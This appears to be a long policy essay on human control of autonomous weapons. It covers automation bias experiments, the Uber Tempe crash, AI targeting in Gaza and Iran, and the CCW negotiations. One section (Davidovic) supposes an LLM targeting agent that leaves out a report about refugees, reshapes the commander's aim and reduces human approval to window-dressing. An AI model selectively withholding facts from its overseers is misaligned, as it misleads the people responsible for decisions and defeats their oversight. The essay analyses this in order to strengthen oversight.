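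To explain the cognitive limit, Schwarz draws on work by the roboticist Noel Sharkey and distinguishes deliberate reasoning, which is slow and suits weighty decisions, from automatic reasoning, which handles routine ones. Automatic reasoning fits fragments of information into a familiar story, suppresses doubt and ignores absent evidence, which in the truck case is the refugees. People dealing with computers tend to use automatic reasoning first, and the faster and more autonomous the machine, the less likely they are to switch to deliberate reasoning. This leads to automation bias, which affects people whose whole job is to review the machine's output. Training and experience might help, but an operator who cannot form an accurate mental picture of an AI system will struggle to notice when it fails.

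The epistemic limit concerns what people can know. An AI system works only with what somebody has turned into data. Labels work well for fixed categories such as chairs and cats, but less well for enmity, identity and other relations between people. The data also come from the past, while war keeps changing. When something goes wrong, the cause can be very hard to find. Schwarz cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms drove the Dow Jones share index down 600 points within minutes, an event that took years to explain. Schwarz argues that to remain the author of a moral decision, a person would need to understand the system's data, where they came from and the logic applied to them.

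The temporal limit arises because armies want these weapons for their speed. Phalanx and SeaRAM, which defend ships against missiles, detect a threat, assess it and respond within seconds. Systems that predict events add a different pressure by presenting each opportunity to act as about to pass. Schwarz suggests this could broaden what commanders regard as a necessary attack or an imminent threat.

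Each limit makes the others harder to overcome. An operator might make up for poor data by thinking harder, but cannot do so with only three seconds to decide. More time would help the operator check the program's reasoning only if that reasoning could be inspected. Schwarz concludes that people may be unable to keep the control needed for a morally meaningful decision, and that their moral agency "inevitably atrophies" in systems built on calculations of cost.

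The word "inevitably" is too strong, because how far people defer to machines is a question for experiments and the answer may vary with the task. The ship defences are also a weak example, since an incoming missile has nobody on board and the main moral risk is hitting something else by mistake. The epistemic limit is the hardest to overcome, because a target profile identifies kinds of object, such as trucks, rather than enemies. It may recognise army trucks almost perfectly without containing any information about whether the passengers are soldiers or people fleeing from soldiers.

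### Judgement in planning and command

The officer in the truck case had more than three seconds to decide, and may have had a whole morning to study the roads, choose the ten square kilometres and ask a lawyer. The cognitive and temporal limits are tightest at the moment of attack, so someone who thinks the real judgement happens earlier can accept much of Schwarz's argument.

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof made the same argument on the same blog in the same month. ICRC's *Autonomous weapons operationalizing meaningful human control* (2018) criticizes discussions of human control as too narrow. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, Ekelhof argued that military practice shows meaningful human control to be neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role. A pilot who releases a satellite-guided bomb may be aiming at coordinates that a planning team in an office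 chose days before, and may never see the building. If that attack involved a moral judgement, the planning team made most of it.

Modern War Institute's *What is meaningful human control anyway* describes a hypothetical autonomous strike that kills six noncombatants, after which the public asks only whether the operator had control. The article extends that question to the designers and to the campaign planner who authorised the weapon for that area. An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, by someone who helped write the early papers on meaningful human control, argues that the concept refers to all the structures people create to manage the conduct of war, and that it never implied physical control of the weapon.

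The lawyer Roorda concluded that existing NATO targeting procedures are enough, because commanders who follow them will use autonomous weapons only where the weapons can behave as intended, and commanders who don't are plainly to blame. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that people can exercise control from a distance in space and time, but they doubt that commanders can do what the procedures would demand. Before deploying such a weapon, a general would have to assess its accuracy, whether it could comply with the law in that place, how much supervision it needed, whether anyone could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could hack it and how well its operators were trained. A general may be ordered to assess all this without being able to. And if the general doesn't feel that the weapon's acts are his or her own, the tracing condition isn't met, however strict the legal duty.

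*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing control with command. Many Western armies already practise "mission command", in which a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. The paper applies this to machines through a story about an unmanned vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to report any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey time and to recommend what to do. A fallen tree then forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this, but the radio fails, so the vehicle takes the detour. The message arrives partway through the detour, and the commander approves.

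Few people would object to that detour. But if the vehicle had been choosing targets, it would have killed people before the commander approved its choices. Hepworth and colleagues say that there is always a chain of human responsibility, because people decided to deploy the machine. That may be true of legal accountability, but it doesn't show that anyone in the chain made a judgement covering what the machine went on to do.

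Spadaro's point that a soldier, unlike a munition, has a basic morality also matters here. A lieutenant with orders to destroy every army truck on a road may see children in the back of one and let it pass. Hepworth and colleagues accept that a machine cannot trust a commander as a soldier does, but they consider bounded confidence in the machine sufficient. That may be enough for carrying casualties, but for an attack the commander would have to make all the judgements in advance.

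A commander can sometimes rely on a judgement made at launch. If a munition spends ten minutes searching an empty stretch of sea for warships, the facts that justified the launch will very probably still hold when it strikes. If it spends two hours searching roads near a battle, refugees have time to arrive. Amoroso and Tamburrini make a related objection to the Dutch government's view that planning can supply the necessary control. Planning may work for targets known beforehand, but it is of little help with targets of opportunity, which nobody has identified at the time of planning. The British Brimstone missile could search a designated area for vehicles by itself, but the Royal Air Force had it modified for the war in Afghanistan so that aircrew could pick out the target with a laser.

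The looser reading of the third test requires only that the officer weighed the risk in that area and period. It therefore seems right for only some attacks. An advance judgement counts if the officer understood what the weapon could not detect and had good reason to think the grounds for the launch would last as long as the munition did.

### When software does the planning too

Defenders of planning and command assume that people do the planning. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, considers what happens if people hand much of it to agents built on large language models. Such an agent would combine drone video, intercepted messages and patrol reports into a single picture for the commander. The commander could tell it that one of several trucks may hold a hostage and ask which one. The agent might detect a little blue, matching the hostage's clothes, in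 footage from each of three cameras.

Davidovic attributes the appeal of these agents to four features. They take the initiative, for instance by sending another drone when the evidence is weak. They interpret unstructured information and loosely worded orders. They break a goal into smaller ones and reorder them as things change. They also remember earlier events and use them to reinterpret new ones. Each feature moves a decision away from people. The agent decides how much evidence is enough and when to consult a human, and it may reshape the commander's aim. It is unclear how far armies have adopted such agents, but the American defence department, in its AI strategy of January 2026, foresees them in everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

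Davidovic argues that human judgement counts only if it forms part of the explanation of why a particular target was hit. A human's approval of a strike is "window-dressing" if it is based on facts that an agent selected. Davidovic compares this to a police officer who gives a prosecutor evidence that the accused owned the right kind of gun and that someone like him was near the scene, but leaves out a video that proves his alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent man. Although she signed the papers, the officer's omission is the main explanation for the mistake.

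Commanders have always relied on facts that other people selected, so relying on such facts can't be the whole objection. The police officer in the comparison is a person, who can answer for leaving out the alibi. If an agent leaves out the report about refugees because it ranked the source as unreliable, the officer who launches may have deliberated carefully and sincerely, but from an inaccurate picture of the situation. That officer would then satisfy the looser reading of the third test in form only.

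The argument applies only to some systems, since Davidovic accepts that human control can reduce the risks from simpler tools, such as software that recognises objects. The munition with its fixed profile is one of these simpler tools. Testing an agent before deployment also involves human judgement, but Davidovic considers that judgement too remote to explain any particular strike. Real-time supervision would need further AI, because no person could follow everything the agent did. Davidovic thinks a ban is unrealistic and proposes better testing, some safeguards that no language model interprets, and limits on how far human judgement may be from the outcome. Policymakers should stop relying on human judgement to make weapons safe where it can have no real effect.

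### Whether a machine's selection wrongs the person it kills

Unlike the arguments so far, which depend on autonomous weapons making mistakes, the dignity argument would apply even if they never made any. As Amoroso and Tamburrini present it, human dignity requires that moral agents make the decisions affecting people's lives, bodies and property in war. Sparrow, whose earlier argument concerned blame, later argued that even enemies stand in a relationship that requires them to recognise each other as persons, and that when a machine selects a target, nobody decides whether that person should live or die.

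The argument applies most directly to an enemy soldier whom a weapon correctly identifies and kills. It fits the refugees less well than it seems to. Nobody chose to kill them, but that is true of the victims of any accident. Killing the soldier is lawful, so no court will call anyone to account for it, and the first two tests do not apply. If there is still a wrong here, a legal definition of control that serves only to assign responsibility for unlawful harm will not cover it.

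Critics reply that using other lawful weapons is no more respectful. A gunner who fires at a map reference 20 kilometres away knows nothing about the people there. A naval mine detonates when a hull passes, perhaps weeks after the crew that laid it has left. Few who make the dignity argument want to abolish artillery. The philosopher Susanne Burri adds that a lion shows no disrespect to its prey, and that a machine following its algorithms shows none either. The comparison fails because people who release a lion into a crowd do show disrespect, and the complaint is against the people who sent the machine.

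The artillery example is harder to answer. Defenders of the dignity argument can reply that the gunner, or whoever gave the order, at least decided to strike that place at that moment. But that differs only in degree from the decision of the officer in the truck case, who chose to strike trucks in one area within two hours. Defenders might do better to appeal to mercy. George Orwell, fighting in Spain, held his fire when an enemy soldier ran into view half dressed and holding up his trousers, because he could no longer see the man as a "Fascist". The law would have let Orwell shoot, and a weapon set to attack anyone who matched a profile of enemy soldiers would have fired.

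Artillery also removes the chance of mercy, so losing that chance doesn't make autonomous weapons uniquely wrong. It is a reason to keep a human decision where a human would otherwise have seen the target, especially when the target is a person. That reason has to be weighed against others, such as the lives a more accurate weapon might save.

### The truck in four versions

Suppose a munition kills refugees in several versions of a case, which differ in whether the launch meets a legal test and a moral one. The legal test comes from a treaty that requires a limited area and duration, a tested target profile, a working means of recall, a trained operator and a named officer who approves the launch. The moral test requires that somebody understood what the munition could not detect, had sound information about the roads, weighed the danger to the people on them and accepted the decision as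 their own.

| | Moral conditions met | Moral conditions not met |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal test met** | The officer studies two days of drone video, finds no civilian traffic and watches throughout with a hand on the recall switch. A family has hidden under the canvas of a truck. | The officer loads the same settings from a template. An AI summary has left out the report about refugees. The officer approves it in 20 seconds and turns to the next one. |
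| **Legal test not met** | The recall link is broken, so the treaty forbids a launch. Trucks carrying rockets are nearing a town. The officer weighs the chance of refugees against the danger to the town, launches and reports the breach. | An untrained soldier activates a munition with no time limit because a screen prompts it. Nobody at headquarters knows that it is in the air. |

If the officer with the broken link had instead known about the refugees and launched for a small military gain, the case would belong in the same cell, like that of the unlawful commander in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example. The conditions establish that somebody made a moral judgement, whether or not it was a good one.

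The two officers who met the legal test would leave almost identical records, listing the same area, two-hour period and certificates, with a name beside the approval. A treaty could make the officers slightly easier to tell apart by requiring them to record, before the launch, which reports they had read and why they accepted the risk. An investigator could then question them about what they wrote. But officers who launch every day would soon fill in their reasons from a template, making the records similar again.

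The officer who broke the rule to protect the town made the most thorough judgement of the four, but might still deserve some punishment. Armies require a means of recall partly because officers who are sure of their reasons are sometimes wrong about the facts.

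## How well people supervise automated systems in practice

Most legal definitions of human control assume that people can notice when an automated system makes a mistake. The power to recall a weapon or override a credit score protects people only if the officer or clerk who holds it notices the error. Psychologists have tested how well people notice such mistakes since the 1990s, at first in simulated cockpits and more recently with doctors and army cadets who take advice from AI.

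### A simulated cockpit

*Automation*, a report Skitka wrote for NASA in the late 1990s, describes an experiment with 80 students. Each completed eight simulated flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced when a gauge or the map called for a response. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

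The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six false instructions that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. If an army published only the overall average, readers would not see how often its operators missed the machine's mistakes.

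Skitka then tried several remedies on 144 students. Adding a second person made no difference, nor did telling students that they must check every instruction or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Explaining automation bias helped a little. Students who had heard about it obeyed 2.59 of six false instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. The finding about the second person is a problem for organisations such as Uber, whose defence in the Dutch driver cases relied on a rule that two employees must agree.

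Even professional pilots seem to rely too much on automation. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning. They had five other indicators to check, and afterwards they said that the warning alone would not justify a shutdown. In other simulated flights, making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect, although pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. A law that names a responsible officer may therefore do little to make that officer more vigilant.

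### Friend or enemy

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a military task. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

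After receiving advice from an AI, people who knew the least about AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge seems to make people more suggestible. But these figures measure how often people deferred to the AI, whether its advice was good or bad, so they can't be read as error rates.

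For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to identify wrong AI advice, they estimate that cadets followed such advice 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

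The cadets also took account of the adviser's record, changing their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when it had supposedly undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. The civilians hardly distinguished between the two. West Point teaches its cadets about AI, which may explain the difference, but the experiment cannot establish that because the groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were better at the task from the start, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right compared with the civilians' 52 per cent, and they took the test three years later.

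This is the most encouraging result for armies, and Kahn and colleagues call it the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The experiment covers only one kind of failure, because participants had no chance to notice something the adviser had missed. The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of the easier rounds. That figure seems to include people whose first answer was already right, so it probably exaggerates both groups' distrust.

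Operators have erred both by trusting automated systems too much and by trusting them too little. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to faulty automated identification and partly to an established practice of relying on the automatic settings. In 1988, the crew of the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A rule that taught operators to distrust automated systems might prevent accidents like the Patriot shootdowns but cause others like the Vincennes shootdown.

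### Doctors and judges

Most experiments with current AI models involve doctors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025, in which 44 doctors each diagnosed six fictitious patients. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and they could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73.3 per cent, against 84.9 per cent for the doctors with error-free advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. About 70 per cent of the doctors consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

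The trial showed that doctors were still vulnerable to bad advice after 20 hours of general training. It compared good advice with bad and had no group without advice, so it doesn't show that the doctors would have done better alone.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a way to reduce automation bias on 72 doctors with similar training. Three of the six ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations again contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw a note on the model's usual accuracy and, for each patient, a coloured traffic light based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other doctors.

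Experience gives people some protection against wrong automated suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. The review reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The conditions were harsh, because the first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

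The best evidence that AI advice improves decisions overall comes from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 doctors 16 dermatology questions each. The doctors answered alone, then saw an answer from the AI system CORA, with extracts from its sources, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

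The sources helped doctors in some cases and misled them in others. When CORA was wrong and a doctor had been right, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, but they are a reason for caution about laws that rely on explanations. A reviewer may read a source that looks relevant, feel that the check is complete and approve a mistake.

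*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI advice to judges, cites several studies in which judges often overrode the algorithm. In one study, judges followed its recommendations 70 per cent of the time. Another found that some judges outperformed the algorithm. There is also evidence that some departures from its advice resulted in longer sentences for Black defendants, which suggests that the judges were biased. How often judges override an algorithm is therefore a poor measure of how well they supervise it, because an override may correct an error or introduce bias.

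### What a reviewer adds

A simple formula shows when human review reduces mistakes. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. The final error rate is then:

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose, hypothetically, that a system gets 10% of its decisions wrong (*e* = 0.10), and a human reviewer corrects 30% of those errors (*c* = 0.30) but changes 2% of the correct decisions to wrong ones (*f* = 0.02). Out of 1,000 decisions, the system gets 100 wrong. The reviewer corrects 30 of these but introduces 18 new errors among the 900 correct decisions, leaving 88 errors, a rate of 8.8%.

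Review reduces total errors only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce, which requires *ec* to be greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. If a better system cuts *e* to 0.05 and the reviewer stays the same, the final error rate is 0.054, slightly higher than without review. A law that fixes the form of review for years could therefore lead to more errors than having no review as systems improve.

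The formula counts all mistakes equally, which would be wrong for weapons. Suppose each of the 1,000 decisions is a proposal to attack. Review then prevents 30 wrongful attacks but also stops 18 lawful ones. Most people would accept that result, and would accept a much higher *f*, because failing to attack an enemy truck is usually less serious than killing a family.

Chanda and colleagues' counts allow the same calculation with real figures. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, so *e* was 0.125. The doctors finished with the right answer in 31 of those 92, so *c* was about 0.34. CORA was right in the other 644, but the doctors finished with a wrong answer in 67 of them, so *f* was about 0.10. In most of those 67, their first answer had also been wrong. The doctors' final error rate was 17.4 per cent, much lower than their 29.2 per cent alone but higher than CORA's 12.5 per cent.

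Other trials have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors working with AI did better than doctors with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. In such cases, requiring a human to decide may make decisions somewhat less accurate. A legislature could still want this rule for other reasons, such as making someone responsible for the decision, but it could not justify the rule as a way to prevent errors.

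These experiments probably understate what people can add, because the doctors saw the same written case as the software. A doctor with the patient in the room can notice things that the written case leaves out. The same applies to weapons. In the invented truck case, an operator with a separate report about refugees might catch many of the munition's mistakes, but one who sees only the munition's own sensor image would catch almost none, because the image does not show who is under the canvas.

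### Policies that assume supervision works

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 policy documents that prescribe human oversight. Some restrict fully automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Others require that officials be able to overrule the algorithm, or that their involvement be meaningful. All of them rest on the assumption that people can supervise algorithms, and Green concluded that the evidence is against it.

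Green also thought such policies do harm. An agency can adopt a faulty algorithm and reassure the public by pointing to the human who checks it. When the algorithm fails, the agency and the company that sold it can blame that person, who is often a junior employee.

Green therefore proposed moving the burden of proof to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. An army could hardly publish a weapon's weaknesses, but it could submit the same evidence to a legislative committee or an independent inspector with access to secrets.

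The experiments since 2021 mostly support Green, though the West Point results suggest that some people supervise much better than others. Policy has changed less. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) finds that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard in the White House's policy framework and in state legislation.

### The crash in Tempe

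The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who take the blame for a system they barely control, like the officer with three seconds to approve a target. The usual example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. She was looking down shortly before the impact, and a television show was streaming on her phone. Her lawyers said she was only listening to the show and had been checking work messages.

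The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her, as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. The company had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking, switched off the manufacturer's braking system during automated driving, and reduced the crew from two people to one.

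The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency. Only the operator, Vasquez, faced criminal charges. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

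Vasquez bears some of the blame, because she could have kept her eyes on the road. But anyone who had read the research on automation would have expected some operators to stop paying attention after many uneventful hours, and Uber chose to depend on one person's attention. Her conviction meant that someone was held legally responsible, but it is much less clear that she deserved the largest share of the blame.

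### Targeting in Gaza and Iran

It is harder to find out how closely soldiers review targets that AI recommends. Kahn and colleagues treat it as established that Israel used two AI systems in Gaza, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search databases of suspected combatants. How long people spent on each recommendation is still disputed.

In April 2024 the magazine +972 published accounts by six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. One alleged he had spent about 20 seconds on each person marked by the AI system Lavender, mainly to make sure the target was male. The officers also said the system was wrong in about one case in ten. If these accounts are accurate, the check could catch only the most obvious mistakes. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify combatants and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

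Kahn and colleagues, citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, think early reports that reviews lasted seconds were probably wrong. They believe the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had decided to accept. If so, responsibility would shift from hurried operators to the people who set the threshold, though the strikes would be no more accurate. Outsiders cannot settle the question without the military's records.

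In the war against Iran in 2026, the American military reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and uses image recognition to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues, relying on reporting by Bloomberg, write that senior commanders received information in minutes that used to take hours or days, and that AI helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period. Davidovic adds that the war revealed how widely the American military uses language models. Neither Kahn and colleagues nor Davidovic reports how long anyone spent reviewing a target, so their accounts don't support a claim that officers approved Iranian targets within seconds.

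Before the war, 20 people using Maven in the army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the 2003 Iraq war. This is a concern because a person who handles a hundred times as many targets can give each one only a hundredth of the attention, unless commanders use the time saved on gathering data to check the results.

### Which legal wordings the evidence supports

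Some evidence supports requiring that reviewers have sufficient time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examined 560 AI-supported assessments by medical experts, who judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25 per cent. The experts changed 29 judgements for the better on the AI's advice and 38 for the worse. Time pressure did not make the harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. More time is not enough by itself, since the doctors in Pakistan had an average of twelve and a half minutes for each patient. A minimum time would rule out 20-second checks but would not ensure that longer checks were effective.

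The content of training matters. Doctors who had twenty hours of training on AI in general still followed planted errors, whereas students in Skitka's study followed fewer false instructions after learning about automation bias itself. A May 2025 draft of the UN text on autonomous weapons, which Kahn and colleagues quote, came closer to this focus on automation bias by requiring measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". The wording would be more useful if it also required operators to practise on examples of mistakes made by the system they will use.

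People supervising an automated system need the authority to refuse its advice, because they cannot correct its errors without it. Yet every participant in the experiments with students, cadets and doctors could reject the advice without penalty, and many still followed it when it was wrong. Soldiers may also annoy a superior by refusing. A rule that gave them the authority to refuse would need to protect those who used it, including those who turned out to be wrong.

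The law could also require organisations to measure how many errors their reviewers catch, since the definitions now assume that review works. A bank could add known errors to the files of the clerk who has 90 seconds for each, and an army could do the same in exercises with its targeting staff. The results would give *c* and *f* for the actual people, screens and deadlines. If the clerk caught three planted errors in a hundred, a court would have better evidence that the review was symbolic than the bank's description of the procedure could provide.

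Such tests might make reviewers look better than they are. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when the automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Someone who supervises a system that fails once in 10,000 cases may never have seen it fail. Planted errors would give that person some practice if they appeared at unpredictable times in ordinary work, not only on the day of the inspection.

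## Whether to set ethical objections aside to reach agreement

Better training and honest tests of reviewers could reduce mistakes by automated weapons, but they would not satisfy someone who thinks a machine should never select a person to kill, however accurate it is. Diplomats drafting a rule on human control can argue about that objection, or leave it out and write down what everybody accepts. In 2018, Schwarz warned against leaving it out. The UN text lost its reference to ethical considerations in the last days of the talks in September 2026, so states have largely taken the course Schwarz warned against.

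### Agreeing on rules without agreeing on reasons

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the best-known defence of setting ethical objections aside to reach agreement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), an article mainly about judges. Sunstein observed that people who disagree about fundamental principles can often agree on a particular result. One supporter of a law to protect endangered species may believe that humans have duties to nature, while another hopes that rare plants will yield new medicines, and both can vote for the law without settling who is right. People on the losing side of such a narrow decision lose nothing more, because nobody has declared their deepest beliefs false.

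Human rights law began in a similar way. The philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in UNESCO's work on human rights in the late 1940s, described how people with violently opposed ideologies had drawn up a common list of rights. They said they agreed about the rights "on condition that no one asks us why".

A rule on autonomous weapons could have the same kind of support. One government might want a two-hour limit on a munition's search because it thinks a human should answer for every death, and another because a munition that flies for too long could attack its own side. The limit protects civilians whichever government is right, as long as officers obey it.

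Setting ethical objections aside is attractive because the CCW decides by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a text. On 3 September 2026, Portugal's delegate told the experts that the chair's draft was not optimal but that Portugal would happily support it, according to the United Nations transcript. France added that the text was not a treaty and that states could refine it later. There would probably have been no text if each government had insisted on its own view of human dignity.

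### Companies and electronic persons

Lawyers can also point out that courts have convicted companies for more than a century, although philosophers still disagree about whether a company is a moral agent or only a group of people who are. In 1909, the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a railway company whose employee had paid illegal rebates to sugar shippers.

Some countries have not set the moral question aside. Germany does not convict companies of crimes, partly because its lawyers have traditionally held that punishment requires personal guilt. It imposes administrative fines instead, and in 2018 Volkswagen accepted a fine of one billion euros over its diesel emissions. The moral doctrine thus affected the penalty's name and procedure, but it did not prevent Germany from penalizing the company.

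In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated robots legal status as "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. In an open letter the following year, more than 150 experts argued that the idea overrated what robots could do and wrongly assumed that nobody else could be held liable. The Commission did not take up the idea, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

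Supporters of setting ethical objections aside can cite the rejection of electronic personhood. Practical objections were enough to reject it, so nobody had to prove that robots lack minds. A robot owns nothing unless somebody gives it money, and a manufacturer might use the robot's liability to limit its own. An insurance fund could pay victims without making robots legal persons.

But both examples concern who is held responsible after harm occurs. Legislators who made companies liable already agreed that railways should not pay illegal rebates and only had to decide whom to punish. The ethical objection to autonomous weapons is about whether an army should carry out a certain kind of killing at all. A rule that identified a liable person for every such death would not address that objection.

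### A weapon that obeys the law

Suppose an army builds a munition that targets soldiers on foot, distinguishes them from civilians better than a human does, and does not attack anyone who is wounded or surrendering. The prohibitions in the December text would not stop the army from using it, because they cover only weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. Anyone who wants to forbid this munition needs a reason from outside existing law, such as the argument that human dignity requires a moral agent to decide who dies.

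Stop Killer Robots, a campaign representing over 270 organisations, relies on such a reason. It asked for a treaty that "rejects the automation of killing" in its *Statement on Ethical Considerations to UNGA meeting on autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The complaint that diplomats neglect ethics also predates the 2026 text. The philosopher Peter Asaro told the same meeting that ethics had not been the main focus of substantive discussion in the CCW for many years. He was delivering the *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025) for ICRAC, a committee of academics who campaign for limits on military robots.

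The ICRC made the most definite proposal. In August 2026 it asked the experts to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ban would cover any weapon designed or used to be triggered by "the presence, proximity or contact" of a person, or whose target profile represents a person in some other way. The quoted words resemble the 1997 mine ban treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ban would clearly cover a profile of a human shape, and probably also one built around the signal of one person's phone, because the phone stands in for its owner. It would not cover the munition in the truck case, whose profile is of trucks, so it would not have protected the refugees.

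The ICRC called for such a ban in 2021 partly on ethical grounds. Its 2026 paper mentions ethical concerns, but the specific reasons it gives for the ban are mostly legal and practical. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not risk killing civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Using a weapon that cannot recognise surrender may also break the rule against giving "no quarter", meaning fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC adds that police forces might adopt the weapons, and that armed groups or criminals might acquire them.

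These reasons may persuade a government that has no interest in theories of dignity, so Sunstein would recommend relying on them. But they depend on facts that could change. If engineers built a munition that reliably recognised surrender, the argument about unlawful killing would be much weaker, though the worry about police and criminals would remain and the dignity argument would be as strong as before. A state that defends the ban only because of legal risk may therefore have to give it up when the technology improves.

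Opponents of a ban also have ethical reasons. The United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020) argues that these technologies can help armies comply with humanitarian law, and that missed opportunities to do so matter as well as the risks. If the munition on foot patrol would spare fifty civilians whom human soldiers would have shot by mistake, that is a moral reason to use it. Leaving ethics out of the talks therefore excludes both this argument and the argument from dignity, although a state that already has the weapons loses less as a result.

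### The Martens clause

Ethics may already be part of the law. In 1899, delegates at a peace conference in The Hague could not agree on how an occupying army should treat civilians who took up arms against it. Belgium and other small countries feared that the great powers' draft would leave these civilians unprotected. The Russian delegate, Fyodor Martens, proposed a declaration to cover whatever the new rules left out, and the conference could continue.

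Modern treaties repeat a version of that declaration, the Martens clause. The December text of the GGE on LAWS includes it as clause II.5. Under the clause, in cases that no treaty covers, civilians and combatants remain protected by principles of international law that derive from established custom, from "the principles of humanity" and from "the dictates of public ...". The preamble of the CCW has almost the same words.

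Lawyers disagree about how much this adds:

- On the narrow reading, the clause is a reminder that customary law continues to apply when a treaty is silent. A weapon is unlawful only if some other rule makes it so.
- A middle reading treats the clause as a guide to interpretation. If a rule is ambiguous, a court should prefer the more humane meaning.
- On the broad reading, humanity and public conscience are sources of law in themselves, and a weapon that offends them badly enough is unlawful even if no other rule forbids it.

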